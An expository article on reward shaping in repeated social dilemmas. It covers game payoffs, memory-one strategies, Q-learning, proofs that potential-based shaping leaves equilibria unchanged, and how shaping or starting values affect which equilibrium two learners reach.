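# Reward shaping to steer learning agents toward cooperation in social dilemmas

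## The games, the learners and the shaping term

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a number as its reward for each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. When two agents learn side by side and each improves only its own reward, they can settle into behaviour that leaves both worse off than they need to be, and neither can escape it alone. Reward shaping is one proposed remedy, in which the designer adds an artificial term to an agent's reward to try to steer it toward cooperation. How well this works depends on the game, how the agents learn and the form of the added term.

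In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story that made the game famous, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells it with two robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

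### Three social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a game in which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection for everyone, yet each player has some reason to defect. With two players and two actions, cooperate (C) and defect (D), four payoffs describe the whole game. A player gets R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. (The letters stand for reward, punishment, temptation and sucker.) Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the conditions that make such a game a social dilemma:

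- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
- 2R > T + S, so two players do better by cooperating than by taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S, or both, so there is some reason to defect.

Under the last condition, a player may defect either to take advantage of a cooperator or to avoid being taken advantage of. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, measure these motives separately, as greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). They then fix R at 3 and P at 1 and vary only greed and fear, which yields three standard games. In each table, the row player's payoff comes first.

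| Prisoner's dilemma | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 2, 3.5 |
| **D** | 3.5, 2 | 1, 1 |

| Stag Hunt | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear are both 1. Chicken has greed of 0.5 but fear of −1, because a player facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Greed has to stay below 1 here, because at T = 4 taking turns would yield as much as mutual cooperation and the third condition would fail. In Stag Hunt, greed is −1 and fear is 1, so nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the only reason to defect is the suspicion that the partner will.

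These conditions are still used. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states greed and fear separately for each player, to cover games where the two players' payoffs differ.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma, played once, has exactly one, in which both players defect. A player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so defecting is better either way.

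In Chicken, neither action is always better. According to W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, the key is to do the opposite of what you expect from the other driver. The equilibria in which players do not randomise are therefore (C, D) and (D, C). Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 3.5 by defecting. In a third equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 2/3 and receives an average payoff of about 2.67.

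Stag Hunt has two equilibria without randomising, (C, C), which is worth 3 to each player, and (D, D), which is worth 1. In a third equilibrium, both players cooperate with probability 1/2. This probability is also the threshold for cooperating, so a player should cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate and defect if it thinks the chance is lower.

So the learners need different kinds of help in the three games. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the difficulty is getting both players to it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

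### Playing the same game repeatedly

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma changes the players' incentives, because each can respond to a defection in later rounds. But if the players knew which round was last, both would defect in it, which would leave no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash, in comments on a draft of Flood's report, distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games with an indefinite number, and pointed out that a strategy of permanent retaliation is an equilibrium in the indefinite kind.

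Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward t rounds ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. One can also read γ as the probability that the game continues for another round. A constant reward of x per round is worth x/(1 − γ) in total, so at γ = 0.9, endless mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 30 and endless mutual defection is worth 10.

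Most work on shaping in this game uses the simplest form of memory, in which players base their choices on the previous round. The state is the last pair of actions, with the player's own action first: CC, CD, DC or DD. A memory-one strategy chooses an action from that state alone. With two possible actions in each of four states, there are sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, five of which often appear by name in the literature.

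| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Grim | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C |

Grim cooperates until someone defects, then always defects. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last action. Pavlov cooperates if both players chose the same action last round and otherwise defects. It is also called win-stay, lose-shift, because the player repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 4 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1.

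Nash equilibrium is a loose test for repeated games because it checks the players' behavior only in situations they actually reach. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating, for example, never have to respond to a defection. Subgame perfect equilibrium is stricter. It requires each strategy to be a best reply to the other after every possible history, including histories that the two strategies would never produce. Learning agents reach such histories when they experiment, so the stricter test is the relevant one for them.

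Tit-for-tat is not always a best reply to itself. Suppose both players use it, and last round A cooperated while B defected. Each copies the other's last move, so A now defects and B cooperates, and they keep alternating. A collects 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, a discounted total of about 21 at γ = 0.9. If A cooperated now instead, both would cooperate from then on, and A's total would be 30. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. Always cooperating is not a best reply to itself either, because the best reply to it is to defect.

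In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) checked all sixteen strategies against copies of themselves, using the payoffs in the table above. The three that passed were always defect, grim and Pavlov. Always defect passes at any discount factor, because a player can do nothing against an unconditional defector to improve its own future.

Pavlov sustains cooperation only if the future matters enough to the players. If one of two Pavlov players defects after both have cooperated, it earns 4 now. Because their actions differed, both defect in the next round and earn 1, then return to cooperating. Continued cooperation would have earned 3 in each of those two rounds, so defection is unprofitable when 3 + 3γ ≥ 4 + γ, or γ ≥ 1/2. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove the general condition, γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can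 Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

The condition is sensitive to the payoffs. If the temptation payoff rises from 4 to 5, the threshold becomes 1, which no player who discounts the future can meet. Babes and colleagues note that players then need two rounds of memory for a mutually beneficial equilibrium, and leave that case to future work.

Grim is easier to sustain, at γ of 1/3 or more, but it recovers poorly from mistakes. After one accidental defection, two grim players stop cooperating until both cooperate by accident in the same round. Two Pavlov players recover from the same mistake after one round of mutual defection. This is why Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, count Pavlov as the only robustly cooperative equilibrium of the three.

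Mistakes affect Pavlov too, by raising the threshold that γ must exceed for it to be an equilibrium. Barfuss and Meylahn derive this threshold for a close relative of the algorithm described next. If each player picks an action at random with probability ε, the threshold in the game above is 0.5/(1 − ε)², or about 0.62 when ε is 0.1. At γ = 0.9, Pavlov stops being an equilibrium once ε exceeds roughly 0.25.

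### How a Q-learner learns

Nothing so far explains how an agent comes to play one strategy or another. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, supplies one answer. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on. In a memory-one game the table has only eight entries. After each round the agent has seen its reward r and the new state s′, and it updates the entry for the action it just took:

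Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the latest evidence. Suppose every entry starts at 0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, and two prisoner's dilemma players who have just defected defect again. The reward is 1, so Q(DD, D) rises from 0 to 0.1. If both defect once more, the evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09 and the entry rises to 0.199. With enough repetitions it approaches 10, the value of endless mutual defection. The entry for cooperating after mutual defection stays at 0 because the agent has not tried it.

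The agent keeps trying both actions by following the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise it explores. Researchers implement exploration differently, so the same ε can mean different amounts of noise. Babes and colleagues pick an action at random, which half the time is the one with the highest estimate. Bertrand and colleagues always switch to the other action, so their agents deviate twice as often at a given ε.

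Q-learning works well against a partner with a fixed memory-one strategy. Each state and action leads to a reward and a next state with stable probabilities, so the problem is a Markov decision process, the setting for which Q-learning has guarantees. The agent learns something close to the best reply. For example, it learns to defect against a partner that always cooperates, and to cooperate with tit-for-tat at γ = 0.9.

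When two Q-learners play each other, neither has a stable environment, because the other is also learning. Leibo and colleagues study independent learners, which learn from their own rewards and treat the other agent as part of the environment. Suppose one agent's partner currently plays tit-for-tat. Starting from mutual cooperation, endless cooperation is worth 30 to the agent and endless defection 13, so it should cooperate. Now suppose the partner's estimates drift until it cooperates in every state. Endless defection is then worth 40. The payoff table has not changed, but the agent's estimates still reflect the partner's old behaviour. As the agent corrects them, its own behaviour changes, which makes the partner's estimates out of date too.

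The usual convergence guarantee does not hold here. Even when both agents converge, the rules of the game do not determine which strategies they converge to. If γ is high enough and exploration is rare enough, the equilibria for a pair of Q-learners include always defect, grim and Pavlov, which produce very different amounts of cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that one has to ask which equilibrium the agents reach, as well as whether they reach one, and that the answer depends on the learning dynamics. Those dynamics depend on the initial values in the Q-table, on α, on ε and on chance. They also depend on the rewards the agents receive during learning, which a designer can change.

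### Adding a term to the reward

In reward shaping, the agent learns from r + F, where r is the game's reward and F is the shaping term. Designers first used shaping terms to help single agents learn slow tasks faster, and soon found that these terms can easily teach the wrong behaviour. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

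Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and the shaping term for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses it when it moves back. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper, illustrates this fix with a toy version of the bicycle problem without discounting. Each step has a reward of -1. If a step toward the goal earns a bonus of 3 and a step away has no added penalty, a step forward and a step back total +1, so the agent earns more by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the potential instead rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, the step back also loses 3, and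 the round trip totals -2, the same as without shaping.

Ng and colleagues prove that adding a term of this form to the reward does not change which behaviour is best. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added term may lead the agent to behaviour that is worse under the original reward.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a designer who wants cooperation might give the state of mutual cooperation (CC) a potential of 10 and the other states 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation receives a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Staying there brings 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 in every later round, and leaving brings 0 − 10 = −10. If the agent stays forever, the penalties for staying, discounted back to the moment of arrival, add up to exactly 9 and cancel the bonus. The shaping term therefore changes when the agent gets its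 reward without changing how much cooperating is worth in the long run.

With a plain bonus for cooperating, by contrast, a player receives an extra reward b each time it cooperates, and the reward is never taken back. Once b exceeds 1, cooperating is the better action against both a cooperator (3 + b against 4) and a defector (b against 1), so the agents are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma.

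Klassen notes that, for a single agent, a potential equal to the true value of each state would make learning easy, so designers try to approximate that value. In a repeated game, however, the value of a state depends on what the partner will do next. At γ = 0.9, DD is worth 10 if both players always defect and 30 if both play Pavlov. A designer who computes the potentials from one of these strategies has therefore already chosen which equilibrium to aim for.

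Ng and colleagues' guarantee for potential-based shaping covers a single agent in a Markov decision process, as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out, so it does not extend to two agents that learn from each other. For such agents, the repeated prisoner's dilemma already has a cooperative equilibrium, in which both play Pavlov, as well as one in which both always defect. The one-shot game has no cooperative equilibrium. Can a potential-based term make learners choose the cooperative equilibrium in the repeated game, and can it create one in the one-shot game?

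## What a potential leaves unchanged in a repeated game

A potential-based term cannot create a cooperative equilibrium in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, or in any other game that lacks one. The term changes a player's total reward by an amount that depends only on the starting state, so it gives the player no reason to prefer one strategy over another. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved this for games with any number of players. Lu and colleagues gave a different proof at about the same time in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*.

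### Why the shaping terms cancel

Suppose play passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. A player's shaping term is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) in the first round and γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) in the second. The second round's reward counts for γ times as much as the first's, and the third's for γ² times as much, so the terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every later potential cancels in the same way. After n rounds all that remains is −Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ), and the last part shrinks to nothing as n grows. Therefore

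shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀),

where a return is the discounted total of a player's rewards.

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can increase its return by changing its own strategy while its partner's stays fixed. Shaping lowers a player's return from every strategy by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the equilibria stay the same. Returns from any later state also shift equally across strategies, so subgame perfect equilibria stay the same too.

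For example, two Pavlov players at γ = 0.9 have just cooperated, and the potential is 10 for mutual cooperation and 0 for the other states. One player considers defecting once and then returning to Pavlov.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Each later round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating: game's reward | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Keep cooperating: shaping term | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −10 |
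| Defect once: game's reward | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 29.2 |
| Defect once: shaping term | −10 | 0 | 9 | −1 | −10 |

Both streams of shaping terms are worth −10, so defecting is worse by 0.8 with the shaping term and by 0.8 without it.

This result is consistent with the fact that Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers only a single agent. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner faces a Markov decision process exactly when the other agents' strategies are fixed. Testing for an equilibrium means fixing those strategies, so the single-agent guarantee applies to each player in turn. During training, the partner's strategy keeps changing, so the guarantee does not cover where the two learners will end up.

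Each player can have its own potential, and the designer can leave some players' rewards unshaped, because the cancellation happens separately within each player's rewards.

### The conditions

The γ in the shaping term has to be the learner's own discount factor. If a designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel completely, and each round that ends in state s carries a permanent bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s). With a potential of 10 on mutual cooperation and γ = 0.9, the bonus is 1 for every round of mutual cooperation. This changes the game by effectively raising R from 3 to 4.

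The potential also has to be bounded so that the leftover γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A potential over four states is always bounded, but one that doubled with each consecutive round of cooperation would grow faster than γⁿ shrinks.

If the game ends after a finite number of rounds, the leftover does not shrink to zero, so Lu and colleagues set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Otherwise, shaping can change the equilibria. For example, if two agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and the designer gives the outcome of mutual cooperation a potential of 10, shaping adds a bonus of 9 for reaching it. Cooperating with a cooperator then yields 3 + 9 = 12, against 4 for defecting, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. According to Bahrpeyma, a terminal potential other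 than zero is harmless as long as it does not depend on the players' actions.

Setting the potential to 0 at the end of the game also explains the γ in the formula, if we read γ as the probability of another round. Play continues with probability γ to a state with potential Φ(s′) and otherwise stops at a potential of 0, so the expected change in potential is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Finally, the potential can depend on the state but not on the action the player is about to take. If it depended on both, the leftover would be −Φ(s₀, a₀), where a₀ is the player's first action. This amount differs between cooperating and defecting, so it could change which is better. Giving cooperation a higher potential would even discourage it, because the deduction for choosing it would be larger. Bahrpeyma concludes that advice about particular actions has to influence how the agent selects its action without changing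 the reward.

A potential can depend on past actions if the state includes them. In the repeated game, the state is the last pair of actions, so a designer may attach a potential to mutual cooperation. A potential could also depend on the last two or ten rounds, but then the state has to include those rounds.

The designer can revise the potential during training, according to a later result by Devlin and Kudenko that Bahrpeyma describes. The terms still cancel if each one uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters, because the agent then loses on leaving a state exactly what it gained on entering it. Many modern learners store past experience and train on it again later. The cancellation fails if the program then updates the potential of the state entered but keeps the old value for the state left.

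### A single round

Lu and colleagues treat a one-shot game as a game with a single state. Since play can only move from that state to itself, the shaping term is

F = γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ,

which is the same whatever the players do. With Φ = 10 and γ = 0.9 it takes 1 off every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Shaped prisoner's dilemma | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

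Defecting is still better by 1 against either a cooperator or a defector. A larger potential lowers all four payoffs further, and a negative one raises them, but neither changes this advantage. Treating the single round as an episode that ends immediately gives the same result, because the terminal potential is then zero and each player loses Φ(s₀) in every outcome.

The same holds for a learner that plays many rounds but maximizes only the current round's reward. At γ = 0 the shaping term is −Φ(s), which depends on what happened last round, so no current action can affect it.

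In one-shot Chicken, mutual cooperation is also still not an equilibrium. Stag Hunt keeps both equilibria and the 50% threshold between them. To make cooperation less risky in Stag Hunt, a designer has to change the payoffs in some other way.

### Which memory-one strategies qualify

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a potential can favour an existing cooperative equilibrium but cannot add one, so its usefulness depends on which equilibria the game already has. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found the same equilibria as Babes and colleagues: always defect, grim and Pavlov. They solved for the optimal Q-values in each of the sixteen cases and checked whether those values agreed with the strategy that produced them.

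A shorter argument explains why thirteen of the sixteen fail. Against a fixed memory-one partner, a player's next payoff and next state depend only on the two players' next actions. So if the partner is about to take the same action in two states, the player's best action must be the same in both.

Some strategies, such as tit-for-tat, prescribe different actions after CD and after DC. When two copies of such a strategy meet in one of these states, one cooperates and the other defects. For both to be acting optimally, the best answer to whatever the other copy is about to do must be the opposite action. But after mutual cooperation both copies take the same action, so neither is acting optimally. No such strategy can therefore be a best reply to itself, which rules out eight of the sixteen.

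The other eight prescribe the same action after CD and DC. In five of them, including always cooperate, a player can raise its payoff from R to T by defecting on a partner who is about to cooperate, and do no worse in later rounds. This rules out those five, leaving only always defect, grim and Pavlov.

The argument ignores exact ties. With the payoffs used here, tit-for-tat passes only at γ = 1/3, where the player is indifferent between its two actions. A potential also preserves ties, so it cannot make tit-for-tat pass at other values of γ.

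### Pavlov's threshold

After CC or DD, two Pavlov players are both about to cooperate. A single defection trades R in each of the next two rounds for T and then P, so Pavlov is strictly the best reply when

R + γR > T + γP, or γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

After CD or DC, the partner will defect next. Defecting then earns P instead of S and restores cooperation a round sooner, so these states add no further condition. Bertrand and colleagues state the threshold correctly in their proposition on Pavlov, but a later sentence has T − P in the numerator. This must be a misprint, because that fraction is above 1 in every prisoner's dilemma.

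At T = 5, where the threshold is 1, no potential can make Pavlov an equilibrium. At γ = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 30 and a single defection 30.2. Adding the potential of 10 on mutual cooperation lowers these to 20 and 20.2, and a potential of 1,000 would lower both by 1,000. Omitting the γ from the shaping term by mistake would make Pavlov an equilibrium, because it in effect raises R from 3 to 4, which lowers the threshold to 1/3. A designer who did this might wrongly credit the potential for the cooperation that followed.

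Longer memory can sustain cooperation at T = 5. One rule that works is to cooperate only if the players' actions matched in each of the last two rounds. When both players follow this rule, a defection leads to two rounds of mutual defection, which lowers the defector's payoff by 2γ + 2γ². That exceeds the immediate gain of 2 from defecting when γ is above about 0.62. A designer could then use a potential that depends on the last two rounds to favour this rule, provided the learners remember both rounds. However, according to *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021), equilibria between strategies with shorter memory remain equilibria when both learners can remember more, so always defect is still an equilibrium.

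All of this assumes the players move at the same time. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that when players take turns and sometimes make mistakes, every stable cooperative memory-one strategy has to randomise after mutual defection. Pavlov always cooperates after mutual defection, so a designer could not use a potential to steer learners to it as a stable outcome in that game.

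### Grim's threshold and its cost

Two grim players who are cooperating each get R in every round, worth R/(1 − γ). If one defects, it gets T once and P forever after. Grim is the better choice when

R/(1 − γ) > T + γP/(1 − γ), or γ > (T − R)/(T − P).

In the other three states the partner will defect from then on, so defecting is best at any γ. Grim's threshold is 1/3 when T = 4 and 1/2 when T = 5. It is always lower than Pavlov's because grim's punishment never ends, which is also why grim is still an equilibrium at T = 5 and Pavlov is not.

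This advantage matters little when the learners explore. Under Babes and colleagues' exploration rule with ε = 0.1, each player takes the action it did not intend in 5% of rounds. When two grim players both intend to cooperate, they both succeed only 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time, so cooperation breaks down after about ten rounds on average. It resumes only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which has a 0.05² = 0.25% chance and so takes about 400 rounds on average.

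| Both players use | Share of rounds in which they intend to cooperate | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlov | 90.5% | 2.73 |
| Grim | 2.5% | 1.15 |
| Always defect | 0% | 1.10 |

Grim is a cooperative equilibrium in theory, but exploring agents that reach it earn barely more than agents that always defect. A designer therefore gains almost nothing by steering agents from constant defection to grim. Pavlov is the only memory-one equilibrium worth aiming for, and it is an equilibrium only above its threshold.

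Grim's punishment can also stop a learner from finding its best reply. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner against a fixed grim partner in a game with R = 4, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 1, where grim's threshold is 2/5. At γ = 0.2 the best reply is to always defect, but the learner settled on grim. Its first defection ended mutual cooperation for good, so it updated its estimate of the value of defecting in that state only once. When Usui and Ueda made the partner err in 1% of rounds, mutual cooperation recurred often enough for the learner to discover that it should defect.

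### Terms that do change the equilibria

Lu and colleagues also proved the converse that, for any shaping term that is not potential-based, one can construct a game whose equilibria it changes. In their example, a player can reach a final state either directly or by way of another state. The shaping rewards total Δ more along the detour than along the direct route, while the original game rewards the direct route with Δ/2 and the detour with nothing. The player therefore goes directly without shaping, but shaping makes the detour better by Δ/2. A potential-based term cannot cause this reversal, because its total is the same along both routes.

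The converse shows only that a shaping reward that is not potential-based can change the equilibria of some game, and it may leave those of a particular game unchanged. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for cooperating is not potential-based, but in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma defecting is still better against both a cooperator (4 versus 3.5) and a defector (1 versus 0.5).

Devlin and Kudenko tested both kinds of term in a game where two agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they choose different ones. One agent can avoid the risk beforehand by settling for 9. Choosing different actions is not an equilibrium, and agents given a potential that was highest for that outcome never settled on it. When Devlin and Kudenko replaced the potential with plain bonuses, including one of 30 for choosing different actions, the loss of 10 became a gain of 20 and the agents learned to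 choose different actions.

A designer can use the same power to produce cooperation. For example, each agent in the prisoner's dilemma could learn from the sum of both agents' rewards, with its partner's reward as the shaping term.

| Sum of both rewards | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating now yields 6 against a cooperator, where defecting yields 4, and 4 against a defector, where defecting yields 2. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, and always defecting is no longer an equilibrium of the repeated game. If S were so low that T + S fell below 2P, mutual defection would also be an equilibrium. An agent can also give its partner's reward less weight than its own, which changes the incentives less.

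At γ = 0.9, this term adds 30 to the value of endless mutual cooperation and only 10 to the value of endless mutual defection, whereas a potential-based term would add the same amount to both. The agents cooperate because they are playing a different game, one without a dilemma. Under the original rewards, each still gives up 1 per round by not defecting. If one of them meets a partner that learns only from its own reward, the partner will learn to defect and get 4 per round, while the agent that values both rewards will keep cooperating and get 0.

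## How a potential changes which equilibrium learners reach

A potential cannot create or remove an equilibrium, but it can affect which existing equilibrium two learners reach. Garrido-Merchán therefore treats potential-based shaping as a way to select an equilibrium. The effect arises early in training, while the learners' estimates are still wrong. A designer could produce the same effect without shaping by changing the learners' starting values.

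### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner shaped by a potential Φ behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose starting values are higher by Φ(s) in every state s.

The proof compares two learners that go through the same experiences. The shaped learner keeps a table Q, and the unshaped learner, which receives only the game's reward, keeps a table U. At the start, U(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s), where Φ is the potential. The claim is that this equality holds at every later point.

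This is true at the start. Now suppose it is true up to some round, in which the learners take action a in state s, receive r from the game and move to state s′. Each learner changes one entry of its table by α times an error, which is the difference between the latest evidence and its current estimate:

shaped error = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

unshaped error = r + γ max U(s′, a′) − U(s, a)

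Replace U with Q + Φ in the second line. Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it comes out of the maximum:

unshaped error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) + γΦ(s′) − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

This is the shaped error with its terms reordered. Both entries therefore change by the same amount, so the gap between them is still Φ(s) and the claim also holds in the next round.

For example, let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, with a potential of 30 for mutual defection (DD). Both players have just defected, and they defect again. A shaped learner whose estimates start at 0 receives 1 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = −2, so its estimate for defecting falls from 0 to −0.2. An unshaped learner whose estimates start at 30 receives 1 and updates toward 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, so its estimate falls from 30 to 29.8. Both learners now rate defecting 0.2 below cooperating, which neither has tried yet.

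The two learners also act alike if their choice of action depends only on the differences between the estimates within a state. This is true of the ε-greedy rule and of softmax, a common rule that gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability. It is not true of a rule that chooses actions in proportion to their estimates, which would give actions with estimates of 30 and 29.8 nearly equal probabilities and would not work with negative estimates, such as in the pair 0 and −0.2.

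Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several learners by including every agent's action and reward in each experience. The induction then works as before. A shaped learner and an unshaped one with different starting values choose the same actions with the same probabilities, so a partner cannot tell them apart.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the equivalence holds only under unrealistically strict conditions, such as identical sequences of experience. That condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because both learners choose the next action with the same probabilities after any given history. They are therefore equally likely to produce any given sequence. Separate runs of the two learners will differ by chance, as would two runs of the same learner.

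A potential that changes during training is an exception, as Devlin (2013) shows in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the designer raises the potential of mutual cooperation by 10 partway through. The next time the shaped learner enters that state, it receives an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9. At α = 0.1, its estimate for the action it took rises by an extra 0.9, while its estimate for the other action does not change. No set of starting values could reproduce this effect, although the game's equilibria remain the same.

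If the potential is fixed and the learner stores its value estimates in a table, the designer can skip the shaping term and use the potential to set the table's starting values, as Wiewiora recommends. Shaping is more useful when the learner uses an approximation such as a neural network, whose starting values are hard to set state by state.

However, not every starting table corresponds to a potential. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the table has eight entries, but a potential has only four values, one per state. A designer who fills in the table directly can give the learner a higher initial estimate for cooperation than for defection. A potential raises the estimates for both actions in a state equally, so it cannot create an initial preference and can only change what the learner learns from its first experiences.

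### Why this matters more with two learners

For a single Q-learner in a fixed environment, starting values affect how long learning takes but not what the learner converges to, provided it keeps exploring and meets the usual conditions for convergence. Wiewiora cites results on tasks in which an agent has to find a goal. If the starting values are too low, learning time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while high starting values keep the growth polynomial in a deterministic environment.

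How well even a perfect potential works depends on the learner's initial value estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent in a 25-by-25 grid, with the true value of each state as the potential. Under this potential, the best action in each state has a shaped value of 0, and every worse action has a negative value. If the learner's estimates start at 0, a best action it has tried has the same estimate as an action it hasn't tried. If they start slightly below 0, the estimate for the first best action it finds rises above the others, and the learner keeps choosing that action.

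With two learners, the starting values can also affect the final outcome. Suppose two players are stuck in mutual defection, and one of them cooperates early on because of its starting values. Its partner now earns 4 for defecting alone, or 3 if it cooperates too, and updates entries in its own table that it would not otherwise have updated. The partner may then choose differently, which changes what the first player experiences next. Devlin and Kudenko point out that shaping even one agent can in this way lead the whole group to a different equilibrium.

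They support this with an older result by Wellman and Hu (1998), in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, who studied agents that trade goods. One agent learned a model of how the others would respond, and the outcome was highly sensitive to its initial beliefs. Depending on those beliefs, the agent could end up better or worse off than if it had never modelled the others. The support is indirect because that agent was not a Q-learner, but a table of starting values also expresses a belief about what each action is worth.

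Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, work out exactly how the equilibrium that learners reach depends on their starting values in a simplified repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their players remember only whether both cooperated in the last round. Over a middle range of discount factors, this restriction leaves two equilibria, always defect and grim. Each player repeatedly moves its Q-values a small step toward the values that are correct against its partner's current strategy.

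Suppose one player starts with always defect and the other with grim. The best reply to each strategy is the same strategy, so each player moves toward the other's. If the defector switches first, both end up playing grim, and if the grim player switches first, both end up defecting. The first to switch is the player whose initial preference is weaker relative to the opposite preference it is moving toward.

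An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Martucci and colleagues show that the size of the players' learning steps changes the basins but not the equilibria. If players jump to their best replies, a quarter of random starts lead to grim. If they move gradually, the share is between 1/16 and 3/4, depending on the payoffs, the discount factor and the amount of exploration.

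A potential would have no effect in this idealised model. It shifts the values of cooperating and defecting equally, both at the start and in the values the players move toward, so neither player's preference changes and neither switches sooner. Ordinary Q-learners do respond to a potential, because they update only the action they have just taken and use a rough estimate of the next state's value.

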